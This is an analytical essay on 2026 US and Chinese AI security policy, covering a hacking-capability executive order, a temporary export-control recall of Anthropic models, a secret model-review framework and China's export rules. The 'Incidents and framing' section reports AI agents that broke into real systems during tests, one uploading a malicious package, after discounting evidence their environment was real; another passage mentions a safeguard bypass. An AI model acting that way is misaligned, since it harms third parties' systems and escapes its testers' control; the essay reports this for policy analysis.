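*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals almost entirely with hacking. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

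The text refers to adversaries who steal American technology but does not name China. It also does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could fall below the threshold. The test might catch some systems at risk of escaping, because an AI system needs hacking skills to break out of a secure computer, but it was not designed to detect whether a system would try.

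The order's record on the four signs of weight is mixed. It had the president's attention, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse the department was supposed to lead. The order created no power to compel developers and explicitly said it could not be used to justify a licensing system. Any later president could revoke it, as Trump had revoked Biden's.

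It also moved responsibility towards the security agencies. Lawfare points out that the government's civilian standards office had tested advanced models until then. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House restricted the work of that office's AI testing centre in the same month. Wæver had warned that the security label tends to put centralised state bodies in charge whether or not they suit the task. The NSA is well suited to judging models' hacking ability, but this does not make it a good judge of their alignment.

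Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum whose main purpose is to speed up the use of the most advanced AI models for national security. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum requires the systems national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement is a precaution against loss of control, but it covers only the government's own tools.

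### A recall and a delayed release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off for all its customers, so the export controls in effect withdrew them from the domestic market too.

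Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes officials' concern, apparently about misuse, that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known weaknesses, which other companies' models could also find. British and American government testers had already helped to probe the safeguards for thousands of hours. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

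The department probably relied on a 2018 law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence because they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials often use this power to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never applied it so broadly. Only a year earlier, the department had announced that it would rescind Biden's AI export rule because the rule would have stifled innovation.

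The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders cannot tell why it singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with the company since February and had labelled it a risk to military supplies. If officials were punishing Anthropic, the recall would illustrate Wæver's warning that those in power can use a claim of danger for their own ends, and would be little evidence of how seriously they took AI catastrophe. Conner, who distrusts the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

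Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers had therefore been without the models for about nineteen days.

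By then OpenAI had also agreed to a request to hold back a model. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

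RANE, a risk analysis company, argued that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays were probably too short to do that. They also affected customers more than research, because a company that cannot sell a model may still be able to use it to design the next one. This limits how much the restrictions could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because if AI systems begin to improve themselves, they will probably do so inside a laboratory, before anyone asks for permission to release them.

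Still, the events of June count against the simplest version of the racing argument. An administration that talked constantly about beating China held back the leading products of two American companies, one of them by force, because it feared what people might do with the models. It accepted some commercial harm in doing so.

### The secret rules

In July, government officials began choosing which companies got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best new hacking models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves which companies could use such models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The White House denied that it approved releases.

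The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models at the end of July but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if the models have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on it told Axios that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and excluded open models, which anyone can download (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account). Excluding them is strange for a policy aimed at misuse, because nobody can recall an open model from thousands of private computers, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did.

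According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the details leaked to the press also left out many of the main concerns about AI safety. The framework may contain more than was leaked, but the public cannot check.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked in August for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and sued in September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the lawsuit as an attempt to enforce that request. The group also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 30 October officials replied that they had found thirty records, totalling sixty pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that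 the framework itself is seven pages long and that one of the legal grounds for withholding it is the exemption for classified information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might help criminals too. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. Two think tanks with very different politics, the Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (in *What Should Be Done*, 2026), agree that the voluntary scheme is really a licensing system. Conner warns that a president could use unpublished rules to favour a company in which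 his family had invested.

Secrecy could also reduce the benefit other countries get from national measures. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the kind of access that let it test Fable 5 before its launch. An American security measure would then make an ally less able to detect a danger to both countries.

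The system may not last either. The clearinghouse, which the government calls GOLD EAGLE, depended on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress acted, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Emergency powers let the government act within hours, but it lacked the staff to judge whether it should. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, blamed the improvised approach on earlier neglect. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which led to an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS quotes his remarks at greater length).

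### Incidents and framing

That summer AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases involving Claude. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models had not tried to hide what they did in these four cases, but had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

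These were small failures of control, because people could still stop the models afterwards. They also differed from the danger that had alarmed the White House in April. Nobody had asked the models to attack real companies, so there was no criminal or foreign spy to keep away from the models.

Mythos best explains the timing of what the government did in 2026, because it gave officials and banks a specific danger that they could check against their own software. The break-ins cannot explain most of it. The executive order, the recall of Anthropic's models and the limits on GPT-5.6 all came before companies disclosed the break-ins, and the secret framework is dated 31 July, the day after Anthropic's first disclosure. The security label alone cannot explain the change of policy either, because the administration had called AI a matter of national security throughout 2025, when it was removing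 rules.

The security label seems to have affected how the government responded more than when. It gave the government a legal power it could use immediately, put the NSA in charge of the threshold and made secrecy seem normal. It may also have narrowed the response to hacking, a danger that security agencies already understood.

After the break-ins, the clearest new pressure came from outside the security agencies. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its framework, and Semafor reports that the attack on Hugging Face strengthened such demands. Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to address some of these problems. The Federal Trade Commission sought documents about safety incidents. The White House was also working privately with companies on safety measures,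 so the security agencies may have done more than is publicly known. In the public record, however, a demonstration of what hackers could do with AI led to restrictions within about two months, while cases of AI acting against its developers' wishes led mainly to bills, investigations and open letters.

One reason may be that officials could already respond to misuse by restricting who could use a model. Such restrictions would not have prevented the break-ins, because the companies' own testers were using the models. To prevent more break-ins, a government would need to regulate how companies test and run AI systems internally. Those rules would take longer to design and be harder to present as defence against an enemy.

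### China's broader idea of security

China's government has also used the security label to support an industrial policy of speeding up AI development, much as Trump's Action Plan later did. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that Beijing had presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He thought historical anxiety about technological weakness and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival had made this easier.

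"National security" covers far more in China than in the United States. The "holistic" concept that Xi Jinping introduced in 2014 includes the economy, culture, the environment and data as well as defence, and it puts the Communist Party's hold on power first. Calling AI a security issue is less of a departure in China because so much of ordinary politics already counts as security. It also gives officials a reason to restrain Chinese companies, since a domestic chatbot can threaten the Party as easily as a foreign one.

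Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their products could influence public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The assessments slow releases somewhat, but they are mostly meant to prevent political dissent, discrimination and other forbidden content. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre could pass and still be dangerous in ways the assessment does not cover.

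Chinese officials have begun to discuss larger dangers. In February 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, which also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A technical framework from that September included the possibility of AI escaping human control, which the American order of June 2026 did not mention. But an entry in an emergency plan does not oblige a laboratory to delay a powerful model. The government has not slowed down in response to its own warnings, and wants AI in use throughout the economy by 2030.

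In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

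The controls would slow the spread of Chinese technology more than its development. They could keep some dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, but they would do little about loss of control, because a laboratory in Shanghai could still build any system it wanted. They also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. Both governments have therefore left a gap for models that anyone can download, which are the hardest to withdraw if they prove dangerous.
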